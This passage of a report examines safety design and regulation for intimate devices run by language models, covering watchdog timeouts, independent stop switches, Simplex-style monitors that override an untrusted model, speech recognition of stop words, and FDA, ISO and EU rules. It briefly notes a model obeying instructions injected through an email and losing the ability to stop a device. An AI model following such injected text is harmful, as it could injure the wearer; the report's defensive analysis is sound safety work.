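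A manufacturer could have the firmware stop the motor two seconds after the last command it received. The app would resend the command every second to keep the motor running. If a stop command were lost or the phone died, the motor would run for at most two more seconds. This would use slightly more battery, and the motor might occasionally cut out when the radio link is poor, but these drawbacks seem minor.

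The Chicago muscle stimulator requires confirmation before starting. This catches some errors that no cap can, especially if the confirmation request includes the intensity and duration. Confirmation is worth requiring before a device starts or exceeds a threshold the wearer chose, but stopping should never require it.

### Buttplug's stop command and ping timeout

Buttplug's *Stop Device Messages* calls its stop commands "possibly the most important messages in the system". Version 4 of the specification, dated January 2026, merged two older commands into one, which every device is supposed to support. A program can give a device number to stop a single device, or leave it out to stop everything. Stopping everything suits an emergency button in an app, because the wearer doesn't have to work out which device is causing the trouble.

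Buttplug's stop command isn't a complete emergency stop. Its specification doesn't provide for a reset, so an app has to block later commands itself. The command also doesn't cover movements to a set position, which devices are expected to finish by themselves, usually within a few seconds. Those seconds could matter with a thrusting machine, so the connector should send only short moves and check for a stop between them.

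Buttplug's watchdog is the ping timeout. A ping is a short message that shows a program is still running, and Buttplug's *Server Architecture* explains the sequence:

1. When an app connects, the server announces the longest gap it will allow between pings, for example 20 seconds.
2. The app keeps sending pings, and each one resets the server's timer.
3. If the timer runs out, the server disconnects the app and stops every device.

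Buttplug's earlier documentation suggests sending pings at half the permitted interval, which here means every 10 seconds. If the app froze, the motor would keep running for about 10 to 20 seconds, depending on how recently the app had sent a ping. A shorter interval would be better for anything stronger than a vibrator.

The timeout is off by default in Intiface Central because, according to the project, the usual type of connection already reveals when an app has crashed, and the server then stops the devices. This is sensible for crashes, but *Server Architecture* lists other cases that the connection may not reveal, including a frozen program and a phone that suspends an app in the background. The invented assistant runs on a phone, which could easily suspend it when the wearer switches to another app.

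The table shows what happens under Intiface's default settings if the connector has no timer of its own:

| What goes wrong | Does the motor stop? |
|---|---|
| The connector crashes | Yes, the connection closes and the server stops every device |
| The connector freezes with its connection open | No |
| The cloud model stops responding | No, because the connector is still running |
| The vibrator loses its Bluetooth link | Only if its firmware stops it |
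| The wearer falls asleep | No |

Turning on the ping timeout would help only with the frozen connector, and perhaps not always. Buttplug's standard client software sends pings automatically in the background, so they may continue while another part of the program is stuck. A ping shows that a program is running, but not that the model is answering or the wearer is awake. Buttplug itself calls the system "more of a vaguely hopeful mitigation than a secure requirement".

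### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have long wanted to use controllers that are too complicated to prove safe. In some aircraft, for example, a complex guidance system steers an autopilot that has passed much stricter certification. In 2001, Lui Sha described a general method that became known as the Simplex architecture. It pairs a safe controller with one that has more features, so that the system gains those features while staying safe (Crenshaw, 2008).

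*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides the design into three parts. With the invented vibrator, they might be:

- a high-performance controller that nobody trusts, in this case the language model
- a safe controller, which does nothing except lower the intensity to zero
- a monitor, which decides from moment to moment which of them runs the motor.

The monitor would let the model choose intensities while the session is within its time limit, the casing is cool and the wearer has responded recently. If any of these conditions failed, the safe controller would take over, so nobody would have to show that the model is reliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally for limiting what a learned controller is allowed to do, without having to verify it.

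The method doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, which matters because most developers rent a model from another company. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex, which relies on checks while the system is running.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to keep the device within its limits. Suppose a heated casing keeps warming by 3 °C after the power goes off. To stay within the 48 °C limit in ISO's sex toy standard, the monitor has to switch at 45 °C or less. Similarly, the monitor on a thrusting machine has to switch before the moving part reaches its limit, because the part needs room to slow down.

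*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether Simplex carries over easily to language models, since an AI agent's failures come from faulty reasoning and from ignoring the expected format, rather than from broken hardware. This is a serious problem for an agent that sends emails, because no simple monitor can tell a disastrous email from a good one. A motor is much easier to monitor, because a short program can compare its intensity, running time and temperature with set limits. Simplex therefore suits the assistant's control of the vibrator better than the rest of its work.

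A stricter design would let the model adjust only the settings of a controller that engineers have already certified, rather than set the motor's speed itself. *Large Language Models in the Loop* describes this as the best trade-off between capability and guarantees. For the vibrator, the model might choose one of twelve tested patterns and make it slightly softer or stronger. Wearers would lose some of the improvisation that hobbyists enjoy, but somebody would have tried every movement beforehand.

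### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is a useful comparison because engineers have spent years making software that controls an actuator on the body without constant supervision. A sensor estimates the patient's blood glucose, an algorithm compares it with a target, and a pump delivers insulin. The sensor then measures the effect, and the cycle repeats.

FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers these systems along with automatic ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It repeatedly refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for such controllers. The standard defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.

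The guidance suggests several kinds of limit on what a device delivers. Two of them, on the level and on how fast it changes, resemble the caps on the vibrator. A limit can also be a minimum. For example, an anaesthesia machine shouldn't give the patient less than 21% oxygen, roughly the amount in ordinary air, whatever its algorithm calculates.

The most instructive limit caps the total delivered over time, including anything "the body has not yet responded to". Insulin keeps working for hours, so an algorithm that used only the current glucose reading might give a second dose before the first had taken full effect, and the two together could be dangerous. Muscle stimulation needs a similar limit. The man who damaged his muscles in an EMS suit felt no pain, so he had no reason to stop the current in time, but a cap on the total might have stopped it.

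When a sensor comes loose, the guidance describes a fallback in which the device:

1. alerts the user and explains why the mode has changed
2. continues treatment at a level set in advance, without using the sensor
3. shows how much it has delivered so far and how to fix the problem
4. asks, before it resumes automatic control, what treatment the user gave in the meantime.

The last step suggests a way to keep the invented assistant from acting on an outdated intensity. After reconnecting, the connector should read the current setting and add it to the conversation before the model can send anything.

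The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how quickly a person can react, because a fallback that relies on the user is safe only if the user has time to respond. Automation makes a timely response harder because people watch a device less carefully once they trust it and can lose the skill to run it themselves. For example, a wearer who has let the assistant run a vibrator for months may not remember where its off button is.

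Another example in the guidance is an algorithm based on a clinical study in which staff changed an infusion once an hour. If the algorithm applies the same rules more often, the manufacturer has to consider what difference this makes. Similarly, a vibration limit that is comfortable when a person changes the speed every few minutes may not have been tested with a model that changes it every second.

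The guidance also recommends logging every mode change and intervention to help explain accidents. A log of someone's vibrator use is far more sensitive than most medical data, as the We-Vibe lawsuit showed. It should stay on the wearer's device and be deleted automatically unless the wearer chooses to keep it.

Doctors can define a healthy glucose range and a sensor can estimate the wearer's level, so an insulin pump's controller has a target and can measure its errors. The target for a system that runs a sex toy is whatever the wearer wants at the moment, which no sensor measures. Engineers of these systems can therefore copy the pump's limits and fallback modes, but not its feedback loop.

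### How long a stop takes

Here is a rough comparison between saying "stop" to the assistant and pressing a button on the vibrator. The time for speech recognition is realistic, but the other times are invented. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports typical waits of 0.31 to 0.76 seconds between the end of the audio and the final text in tests of eleven live systems.

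| Step | Through a cloud model | Button on the vibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the word or pressing the button | 0.50 s | 0.20 s |
| Turning the speech into final text | 0.75 s | – |
| Sending data to the model and back | 0.20 s | – |
| Model writes the tool call | 1.50 s | – |
| Connector, Intiface and Bluetooth | 0.15 s | – |
| Firmware turns off the motor | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Total | 3.15 s | 0.25 s |

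A three-second delay in stopping an ordinary vibrator is unpleasant but unlikely to injure anyone. A thrusting machine making two strokes a second would complete about six more strokes, compared with half a stroke if the wearer pressed the button. A painful muscle contraction would last about 13 times as long as it would with the button. The model could also add far more than 1.5 seconds to the delay, since the Chicago system took 23.6 seconds to plan a movement.

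Ordinary software could look for the word "stop" in the transcript and send the stop command itself. This removes the need for the model and its connection and cuts the total time to 1.45 seconds. If the speech recogniser also runs on the phone, the spoken stop will work without the internet.

The risk that a spoken stop never arrives matters more than the delay. A spoken stop relies on the speech recogniser, the internet connection, the model and the Bluetooth link, while the button uses none of them. If each of the four worked 99% of the time and failed independently, all four would work only 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of the time, so about one spoken stop in 25 would fail.

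### Will the system hear "stop"?

People don't always say "stop" clearly. They may be crying, slurring their words or whispering because someone is in the next room, or they may have a disability that affects their speech. Systems that transcribe ordinary speech almost perfectly can do much worse with such speech.

Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven speech recognition systems on recordings of 107 people reading the same well-known passage, first normally and then in a whisper. With normal speech, every system had a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the correct text) of at most 2.5%. With whispered speech, six systems missed fewer than 2% of the words, but the other five missed between 7% and 31%.

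Missing words are the worst kind of error for a stop command, because nothing shows that anyone spoke. The cause is often a filter rather than the recogniser itself. Many apps filter out audio they classify as silence, which can include whispers. A version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, missed 39.1% of whispered words with such a filter, compared with 10.4% for a version without one. In a smaller test, relaxing the speech detection used with another model, Qwen3-ASR, cut its missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. A developer who tests only the recogniser could miss this problem.

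Several other results in the study bear on stop words:

- Two systems each cut off the last three or more words of 4 out of 16 whispered messages. A wearer who whispers "that's too much, please stop" might lose the part that matters.
- With a distant microphone and several people talking, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because of missing words.
- With only English selected, three systems lost the other language in 86% to 99% of two-language recordings. A bilingual wearer who is frightened may well say "stop" in their first language.

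A system that misses someone's whisper once will probably miss it again, so saying the word again helps less than it would if errors were independent. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of failure, three attempts would all fail only 2.7% of the time. But the errors were spread unevenly across speakers. With one of the weaker systems, 45 of the 107 speakers had whispered error rates of 20% or more.

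For impaired speech, the evidence mostly concerns dysarthria, in which a neurological condition affects the muscles used for speaking. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) compared 25 systems on 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or ALS (a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement). The best system had an error rate of 13.4%, and errors rose sharply with the severity of the impairment. That system was the same Qwen3-ASR model that lost so many whispered words when run with its default speech detection, so a good result on one kind of difficult speech doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

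Telling a model about the speaker's diagnosis didn't help, and often made its transcripts worse. Extra training on dysarthric speech cut one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.6% for speakers whose recordings weren't in the training data.

*Re-Sonance* (2026) used a language model to repair poor transcripts. The error rate fell from 21.6% to 13.7% for people with mild dysarthria, but rose slightly for people with severe dysarthria, who need the help most. Repair also seems risky for stop words, because a model that makes a garbled sentence more plausible could remove an unexpected "stop".

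Distressed speech has had much less attention. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) tested four recognisers on three collections of emotional speech in English. Whisper did best, with error rates from 12.3% to 34.8%, and the worst system reached 58.5%. The recordings also differed in noise and vocabulary, so emotion may not have caused most of the errors. The results also don't show how well a system would recognise speech from someone in pain or panicking.

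All of these studies measured errors in whole sentences, which isn't the same as the chance of missing one short word. Detecting only "stop" and a safeword is easier than transcribing anything a person might say. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which small-vocabulary systems trained on one speaker did better for people with severe dysarthria than systems meant for everyone. It also describes training and running a personal recogniser on the user's hardware, so the recordings never leave their devices. A wearer could similarly record their stop words during setup, including whispered ones, and check that the vibrator stops.

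The detector should be easy to trigger, even though it will sometimes turn off the motor when the wearer says "don't stop". That is irritating, but the wearer can restart the motor. A safeword such as "red" causes fewer false alarms, but the detector should still respond to "stop" except during agreed role-play.

### Must stops be independent of the model?

The reason to make a stop independent of the model is that the model is often why the wearer needs it. If the model has misread a request, obeyed instructions in an email or become stuck, a stop that goes through it is likely to fail at the same time. Improving the model makes this less common, but a model failure can still disable the stop unless the two are separate.

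At least one stop must work without the model, but the model should also be allowed to stop the device, because forbidding this would make wearers less safe. A wearer who says "my leg's cramping" hasn't used a stop word, so a simple detector won't respond, while a good model probably will. Letting the model turn off a vibrator carries little danger, since the worst result is an interrupted session.

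Safeguards that don't depend on the model can still fail together if they all run in one phone app and it crashes. For most vibrators, the obvious backup stop is the power button on the device, provided it overrides the app. A manufacturer can test this by running the motor at full power from a phone, freezing the app and pressing the button. The motor should stop and stay off when the app recovers.

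The wearer must be able to operate the stop switch in the position they will be in when they need it. Someone who can't reach a button or can't easily use their hands could have a switch that responds to a foot, a turn of the head or a puff of air. The switch could connect to the device by cable so that it doesn't rely on the phone.

Users need controls that work without the model: a release for a lock, and a way for the patient to take over treatment for an insulin pump. A separate button that only cut the power could be dangerous on either device.

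Caps on intensity, rate of change and duration do not prevent unwanted touch, because a stranger's command can stay within all of them. Engineers can define a safe temperature, but no intensity above zero is welcome from everyone at every moment.

A good stop limits how long unwanted touch lasts. A watchdog can do a bit more if it checks that the wearer is still taking part, rather than that a program is still running. Some machines run only while the operator holds down a switch, and a vibrator could work the same way, with a small squeeze switch in the wearer's hand. The motor would stop if the wearer fell asleep, changed their mind or dropped the switch in alarm, and nobody would have to recognise a word or interpret the wearer's silence.

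Many wearers would find it tiresome to keep holding a switch, and this should be optional for devices that are easy to remove. It makes more sense for muscle stimulators and thrusting machines, which can cause an injury in a few seconds. Even then, holding the switch shows only that the wearer is willing to continue with what they believe is happening. Someone who thinks their partner is in control will keep holding it for an impostor.

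## Medical-device rules and consumer-product rules

A product's intended purpose, meaning the use its manufacturer claims for it, mostly determines whether the law requires any of the safeguards discussed so far, such as a motor that stops when commands stop arriving or a lock with a manual release.

### Five similar products

In the United States, a medical device is roughly a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA judges the intent largely from the wording of the maker's packaging, instructions and advertising.

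The FDA leaves vibrators sold for pleasure to consumer law, but the same vibrator is a medical device if it is marketed to treat sexual dysfunction. The federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Genital vibrator for therapeutic use*, covers vibrators "intended and labeled" for treating sexual dysfunction or for use alongside Kegel exercises, which strengthen the pelvic floor.

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Makers of many Class II devices must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, a much more demanding review.

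The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations has entries for other devices closely related to the vibrator. *Therapeutic vibrator* covers products for relaxing muscles and relieving minor aches, and *Powered vaginal muscle stimulator for therapeutic use* covers products that pass current through the vaginal muscles.

| Product | What the maker claims | US status |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrator | Pleasure | Consumer product |
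| Handheld vibrator | Relief of minor aches | Class I, no 510(k) |
| Genital vibrator | Treatment of sexual dysfunction | Class II, no 510(k) |
| Skin-electrode muscle stimulator | Better performance of healthy muscles | Class II, 510(k) needed |
| Vaginal muscle stimulator | Treatment of sexual dysfunction through better muscle tone | Class III, premarket approval |

A seller's claims about a product's purpose determine whether device law applies. If it does, the rules also depend on how dangerous the product is, so electric current is regulated more strictly than a motor. The results can still look odd, because a company that sold nearly the same vaginal electrodes for pleasure rather than treatment might face no premarket review. The FDA could argue, however, that anything designed to contract muscles is intended to affect a function of the body and is therefore a medical device.

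Makers also have some freedom in how they word their claims. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules against low-risk "general wellness" products, and its policy allows claims about sexual function for these products as long as the claims don't mention a disease. A company can therefore stay under consumer-product rules if it promises a better sex life, but not if it promises to treat sexual dysfunction.

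### When the user adds the model

If the wearer of either vibrator installs a hobby connector and lets Claude control the device, the pleasure vibrator is still a consumer product and the therapeutic one is still a Class II device, because the wearer isn't the maker and hasn't made any claims about it. But any testing the maker did covered the device as sold, without a language model choosing the intensity.

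The makers can't ignore such uses completely. ISO's sex toy standard, ISO 3533, tells manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes unintended uses that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Few people would have predicted in 2016 that owners would connect vibrators to chatbots, but hobby connectors now exist, so the maker of a compatible toy should consider what happens if a program runs it at full power for an hour.

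Publishing a connector differs from using one because the author may make medical claims about it. If an author claims on a web page that Claude and a vibrator together will treat pain during sex, the connector itself could count as a medical device. Most hobby authors make no such claims, and companies that offer general chat models usually don't either.

The home-built combination therefore has no manufacturer. One company may have assessed the vibrator and another tested the model, but nobody had to assess what the two do together.

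### What a cleared muscle stimulator had to show

In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a mains-powered muscle stimulator from Guangzhou Longest that sends current through electrodes on the skin. One of its stated uses is to improve the performance of healthy muscles, so a stimulator can be a medical device even if its user isn't ill. This is slightly at odds with the regulation quoted in Innolitics' *Portable Electro Stimulation Therapy Device*, which defines powered muscle stimulators as "intended for medical purposes".

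Longest compared its device with the Compex Sport Elite 3.0, a stimulator already on sale. At the same electrical resistance, the new device could deliver up to 108.8 milliamps, and the Compex up to 120 milliamps. Laboratory tests covered the shape of the current, electrical safety, skin irritation, software and the effects of ageing. The company didn't need to test the device on animals or run a clinical trial.

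The stimulator has a user override and cuts its output automatically if there is an overload or no load. Its sessions can last up to 95 minutes, much longer than the session that damaged the muscles of the man in the EMS suit, although a suit stimulates far more of the body. Clearance means that a device is about as safe and effective as a similar one when used as labelled, not that every permitted setting is safe for everyone. Longest's device is available only on prescription.

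The clearance provides even less evidence about control by a language model, because the device has no Bluetooth or internet connection. A maker that added these connections and a chatbot to choose the settings would probably need a new 510(k).

### Software and electrical safety

Much of the detail in medical-device regulation comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its standards are formally voluntary, but manufacturers usually satisfy regulators by following them.

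IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the life cycle of medical-device software. The maker must specify what the software should do, design it, test the parts and the whole, track every version, and deal with problems after release. The extent of these requirements depends on the harm a failure could cause. Software in safety class A can't cause injury, software in class B can cause minor injury, and software in class C can cause serious injury or death.

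When choosing a class, the maker can count safeguards outside the software. If a vibrator's hardware limits its intensity, running time and temperature so that no command could injure anyone, the software that picks the intensity could be in class A, which requires less paperwork.

A rented language model fits IEC 62304 less well. The standard allows a device maker to use software that others developed without its controls, but the maker has to specify what it needs from that software, record the version and review the known faults. The provider of a language model may update the model without much notice and can't supply a complete list of its faults. The maker would need access to a fixed version and have to repeat its tests before moving to the next one.

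The IEC 60601 series covers medical electrical equipment. Longest's summary lists 2020 editions of the parts on basic safety, electromagnetic interference and usability, and a 2016 edition of the part on nerve and muscle stimulators. The usability part is the most directly relevant to wrong commands, because a person who misreads a display can choose a dangerous setting as easily as a model can.

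### Cybersecurity and incident reports

Section 524B of the US device law sets the cybersecurity requirements. It applies to a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. According to U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company that files a premarket submission for one must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including coordinated disclosure
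- keep the device and its related systems secure, and release patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible
- provide a list of the software components, including open-source ones.

These duties began on 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The phrase "related systems" matters for app-controlled devices because the flaws in the Cellmate and in Lovense's accounts were on servers rather than in the hardware.

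Section 524B applies only to companies that file a premarket submission, and makers of therapeutic genital vibrators are normally exempt from filing one. An app-controlled vibrator sold to treat sexual dysfunction could therefore go on sale in the US without the FDA checking its security. A device can lose this exemption if it works in a fundamentally different way from others of its type. It seems unsettled whether using a language model to choose the intensity counts as such a difference.

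Makers of exempt devices still have some duties. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that makers of software-automated devices in every class must follow the design and development requirements of ISO 13485, a quality-management standard that FDA rules now incorporate. The guidance, which in February replaced a June 2025 version, also extends its nonbinding security recommendations to exempt devices.

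The FDA's security expectations are sensible. The agency wants makers to treat an attack on a known weakness as a foreseeable failure, and it includes authorisation among its security objectives. It also expects makers to do more security work when a device connects to other systems. A simple thermometer needs few protections by itself, but many more if it forms part of a safety-critical control loop. By the same reasoning, a vibrator with one button needs less security work than the same vibrator controlled by an assistant that reads email.

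After the sale, makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. A maker might therefore have to report that a muscle stimulator ignored a stop command, even if nobody got hurt. The system is weaker for intimate devices because makers can report only the problems they learn about, and an embarrassed wearer may not tell anyone.

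### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA has no settled policy on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper stresses that it is neither guidance nor draft guidance. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by early November.

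The paper suggests judging risk on two scales. One is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. The other is how much the software does by itself, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, gives its four levels:

1. It provides information without directing anyone to act.
2. It directs someone to take an action.
3. It acts under the supervision of a health professional.
4. It acts with full autonomy.

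An assistant that ran a therapeutic vibrator at home would presumably be at the fourth level, because no health professional would supervise it. The scale has no obvious place for supervision by the wearer, who can feel the effect of every command. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that functions for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise errors. This concern applies to muscle damage, which the wearer may not feel, but not to a vibration that is too strong.

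The paper proposes a testing process modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests, called benchmarks, and its maker would then confirm the results in something closer to clinical use. Lenz objects that the paper never discusses how makers should specify what a generative device is supposed to do, though the pass mark depends on that specification. The invented assistant has this problem because "gentle" has no agreed value to test against.

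Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the FDA paper leaves a more basic question unanswered, namely which AI functions are medical devices. The FDA paper also treats agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with outside tools, as a subject for more questions. Business groups want to keep the category of medical devices narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

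There is no precedent to follow either. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, but apparently none that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The closest is RecovryAI's app for patients, which received a breakthrough designation in March 2026, a status that speeds up review but doesn't permit sale. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

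Formal rules could be years away. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. Until then, a company that wants to sell a medical muscle stimulator run by a language model would have to work out the requirements with the FDA case by case.

### ISO 3533, the sex toy standard

The consumer route has its own voluntary standard for sex toys, ISO 3533. According to the Swedish standards institute SIS (2021), it began with a Swedish surgeon whose study had found a rise in incidents involving sex toys. Erotic Trade Only's *Introducing ISO 3533, the world’s first sex toy safety standard* reports that 75 experts from 19 countries worked on it, including manufacturers, retailers and medical professionals.

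ISO 3533 covers products for sexual use that touch the genitals or anus, and it isn't primarily intended for medical devices. It has sections on retention, locks and rings, moving parts, vibration, heat, materials, cleaning and the information that comes with the product, but none on software, security or personal data.

The final ISO draft has one sentence on connectivity, which requires that the body-contacting unit of a remote-controlled product have "a clear and simple way to turn it off". The published standard keeps a section with the same title as the draft's. The requirement gives the wearer a way to stop the device that is independent of the model, but a toy could comply and still restart when the next command arrives.

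The more general parts of the standard can fill some of the gaps. ISO requires a new risk evaluation after any change to the product, so a company that adds an AI companion to its app arguably has to assess an existing vibrator again, because it now has a new kind of operator. A manufacturer that takes foreseeable misuse seriously would also assess the risk of hijacking. Neither conclusion is explicit, however, and a less careful company could follow the standard without considering software at all.

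The 2021 edition is still current, but ISO has had it under periodic review since 15 July 2026, so this is a good time to propose changes.

### Consumer law in the EU, the UK and the US

In the European Union, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. It requires consumer products to be safe. The factors to consider include any "evolving, learning and predictive" functions and, where an attack could affect safety, protection from malicious third parties. A vibrator manufacturer could therefore hardly claim that the regulation has no bearing on hijacking, although it doesn't specify how to secure the device. The regulation also recognises that products can harm mental health, and it requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of accidents that cause death or serious harm to health.

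The Cyber Resilience Act is much more specific. It covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, together with any remote service that the maker provides and the product needs, such as the server that relays a partner's commands. The duties arrive in two stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. This includes products already on sale.
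- From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale and must resist unauthorised access. Makers also have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and have a policy for coordinated disclosure.

If the reporting duty had existed in 2021, it would have covered the attack on Cellmate owners, because someone was using the flaw to demand money. A researcher's report alone wouldn't trigger the duty without signs of an attack. From December 2027, a maker would find it very hard to defend leaving a known flaw in place for 14 months. The Act exempts products that EU medical-device law covers, because that law has its own security requirements.

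British law requires less. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has barred makers of connectable products from using the same default password on every unit. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, though they can choose the period. The password rule applies to products that have passwords, so it might not have helped with the Lovense Hush, which let any nearby phone connect without one. The Act's definition of a connectable product may also exclude a Bluetooth toy that can connect to only one other device at a time. Medical devices are mostly exempt here too.

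The EU's AI Act probably affects most AI-controlled sex toys only lightly. Companion apps must make it clear that the user is talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The heavier duties apply to uses listed as "high-risk", which include recognising emotions from biometric data, such as voice or heartbeat, but not controlling a vibrator. A toy that guesses its wearer's mood from their breathing could therefore be high-risk. One that guesses it from typed messages probably isn't, though it could make the same mistakes about consent.

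An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses, including emotion recognition, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment under certain other EU safety laws. Those products can include medical devices, so a therapeutic stimulator run by a model might have to meet both the high-risk duties and the medical-device rules.

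American consumer law has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act that covers sex toys. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but nobody has to review the product before it goes on sale.

### How the two routes handle the four failures

| Failure | Medical route | Consumer route |
|---|---|---|
| Remote hijacking | Section 524B applies if the maker files a premarket submission; otherwise the FDA's detailed security advice isn't binding | ISO 3533 asks only for an off switch; EU security duties start fully in December 2027; the UK sets three basic duties |
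| Prompt injection | Risk management and software testing should cover it, but there are no rules specific to language models | EU product safety law covers malicious outsiders in general terms |
| Wrong command | Software testing, usability work and output limits all address it | The maker's own risk assessment, plus a few fixed limits such as the one on heat |
| Misread consent | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, apart from the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition |

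Medical-device rules are clearly stronger than consumer-product rules on wrong commands, because medical regulators have spent decades dealing with machines that deliver the wrong dose. Their lead on hijacking is smaller than it looks. For a therapeutic vibrator sold in the EU and the US, the US medical rules may soon require less security than the EU consumer rules require for an equivalent vibrator sold as a consumer product.

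Prompt injection fits awkwardly into both medical-device and consumer-product rules, because security law is mostly designed to keep outsiders from gaining access, and an attacker can inject instructions through an email without gaining access. A regulator could still treat the result of an injection as a foreseeable risk.

The last row is nearly empty because neither kind of law was written for a machine that has to judge, minute by minute, whether someone still wants to be touched. Doctors obtain consent to treatment and companies obtain consent to collect data, but device rules leave it to the operator to notice when someone changes their mind.

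### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

When one company sells the whole system, such as a toy maker whose companion runs on a rented model, it can't just blame the model if the product hurts someone. According to ISO's standard, using a subcontractor doesn't reduce a manufacturer's legal responsibilities, and the same applies to importers. The FDA takes a similar view of medical devices. Covington writes that the device maker has to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplied the model.

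It makes sense to give the device maker the main responsibility, because the maker knows how strong the motor is and can limit it, while the provider of a general model can't test the model with every motor someone might attach. Hospitals and doctors want to shift responsibility even further away from users. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that their groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is stronger for someone using a vibrator at home, who has less training than a doctor and no hospital to check the product first.

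A device maker can't see inside the model, so the provider has to share some information. In a discussion paper, the FDA suggests that providers could voluntarily give the agency files describing their models, which device makers could then cite with permission. The agency also asks how device makers could detect and respond to a model update, for example through contracts or technical controls. In the EU, the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

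With a home-built system, responsibility depends on which part failed. Suppose the wearer connects Claude to the vibrator through a free connector:

- The casing burns the wearer after an hour at full power. The device maker is mostly at fault, because the casing should stay below a safe temperature whatever the software requests.
- The connector confuses a percentage with a step number, and the motor runs much too hard. This is the connector author's mistake.
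- The wearer asks for something gentle and the model chooses 0.9. The model made the error, but its provider never offered it for this purpose, and the connector's author could have added a cap.

The law may not follow this moral division. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. But it excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exclusion. A hobbyist would therefore have few duties under either law for giving away a connector, but could have many for selling the same code. EU product safety law also does not treat people as manufacturers when they modify a product for their own use.

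These exclusions are reasonable because few people would share free code if a bug could bankrupt them. But they may leave someone hurt by a free connector with nobody to claim against, so the limits in the device itself matter more.

### Should intimate devices have to meet medical standards?

A simple solution would be to regulate every powered device for intimate use as a medical device, however it is marketed. A burn does the same harm whether the buyer wanted therapy or pleasure, so it seems arbitrary to require tested software and incident reports only for devices sold as therapy. The reports would also help fill the gap in the injury data.

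Medical-device law already covers some products regardless of what their makers claim. American law treats contact lenses as medical devices even if they only change the colour of the wearer's eyes. EU medical-device law also covers a list of products without a medical purpose, including dermal fillers and equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. A regulator could add muscle stimulators or electronic locks to such a list.

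Requiring "medical standards" would add less protection than one might expect. If the US put pleasure vibrators in the same category as therapeutic ones, their makers would still be exempt from filing a 510(k), and therefore from section 524B. Medical status also doesn't guarantee good security, as the recalled insulin pumps showed, though it did let an agency warn patients and oversee the recall.

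Cost is a more serious objection. Longest's clearance shows that the process doesn't always require a clinical trial, but it does require laboratory tests, a quality system and staff to run it. Many toy companies are small, and Qiui said it lacked the money even to repair its server. Some companies might respond by removing the app, which would make their products safer. Others might ignore the rules and sell from abroad through online marketplaces, leaving buyers with fewer law-abiding companies to choose from.

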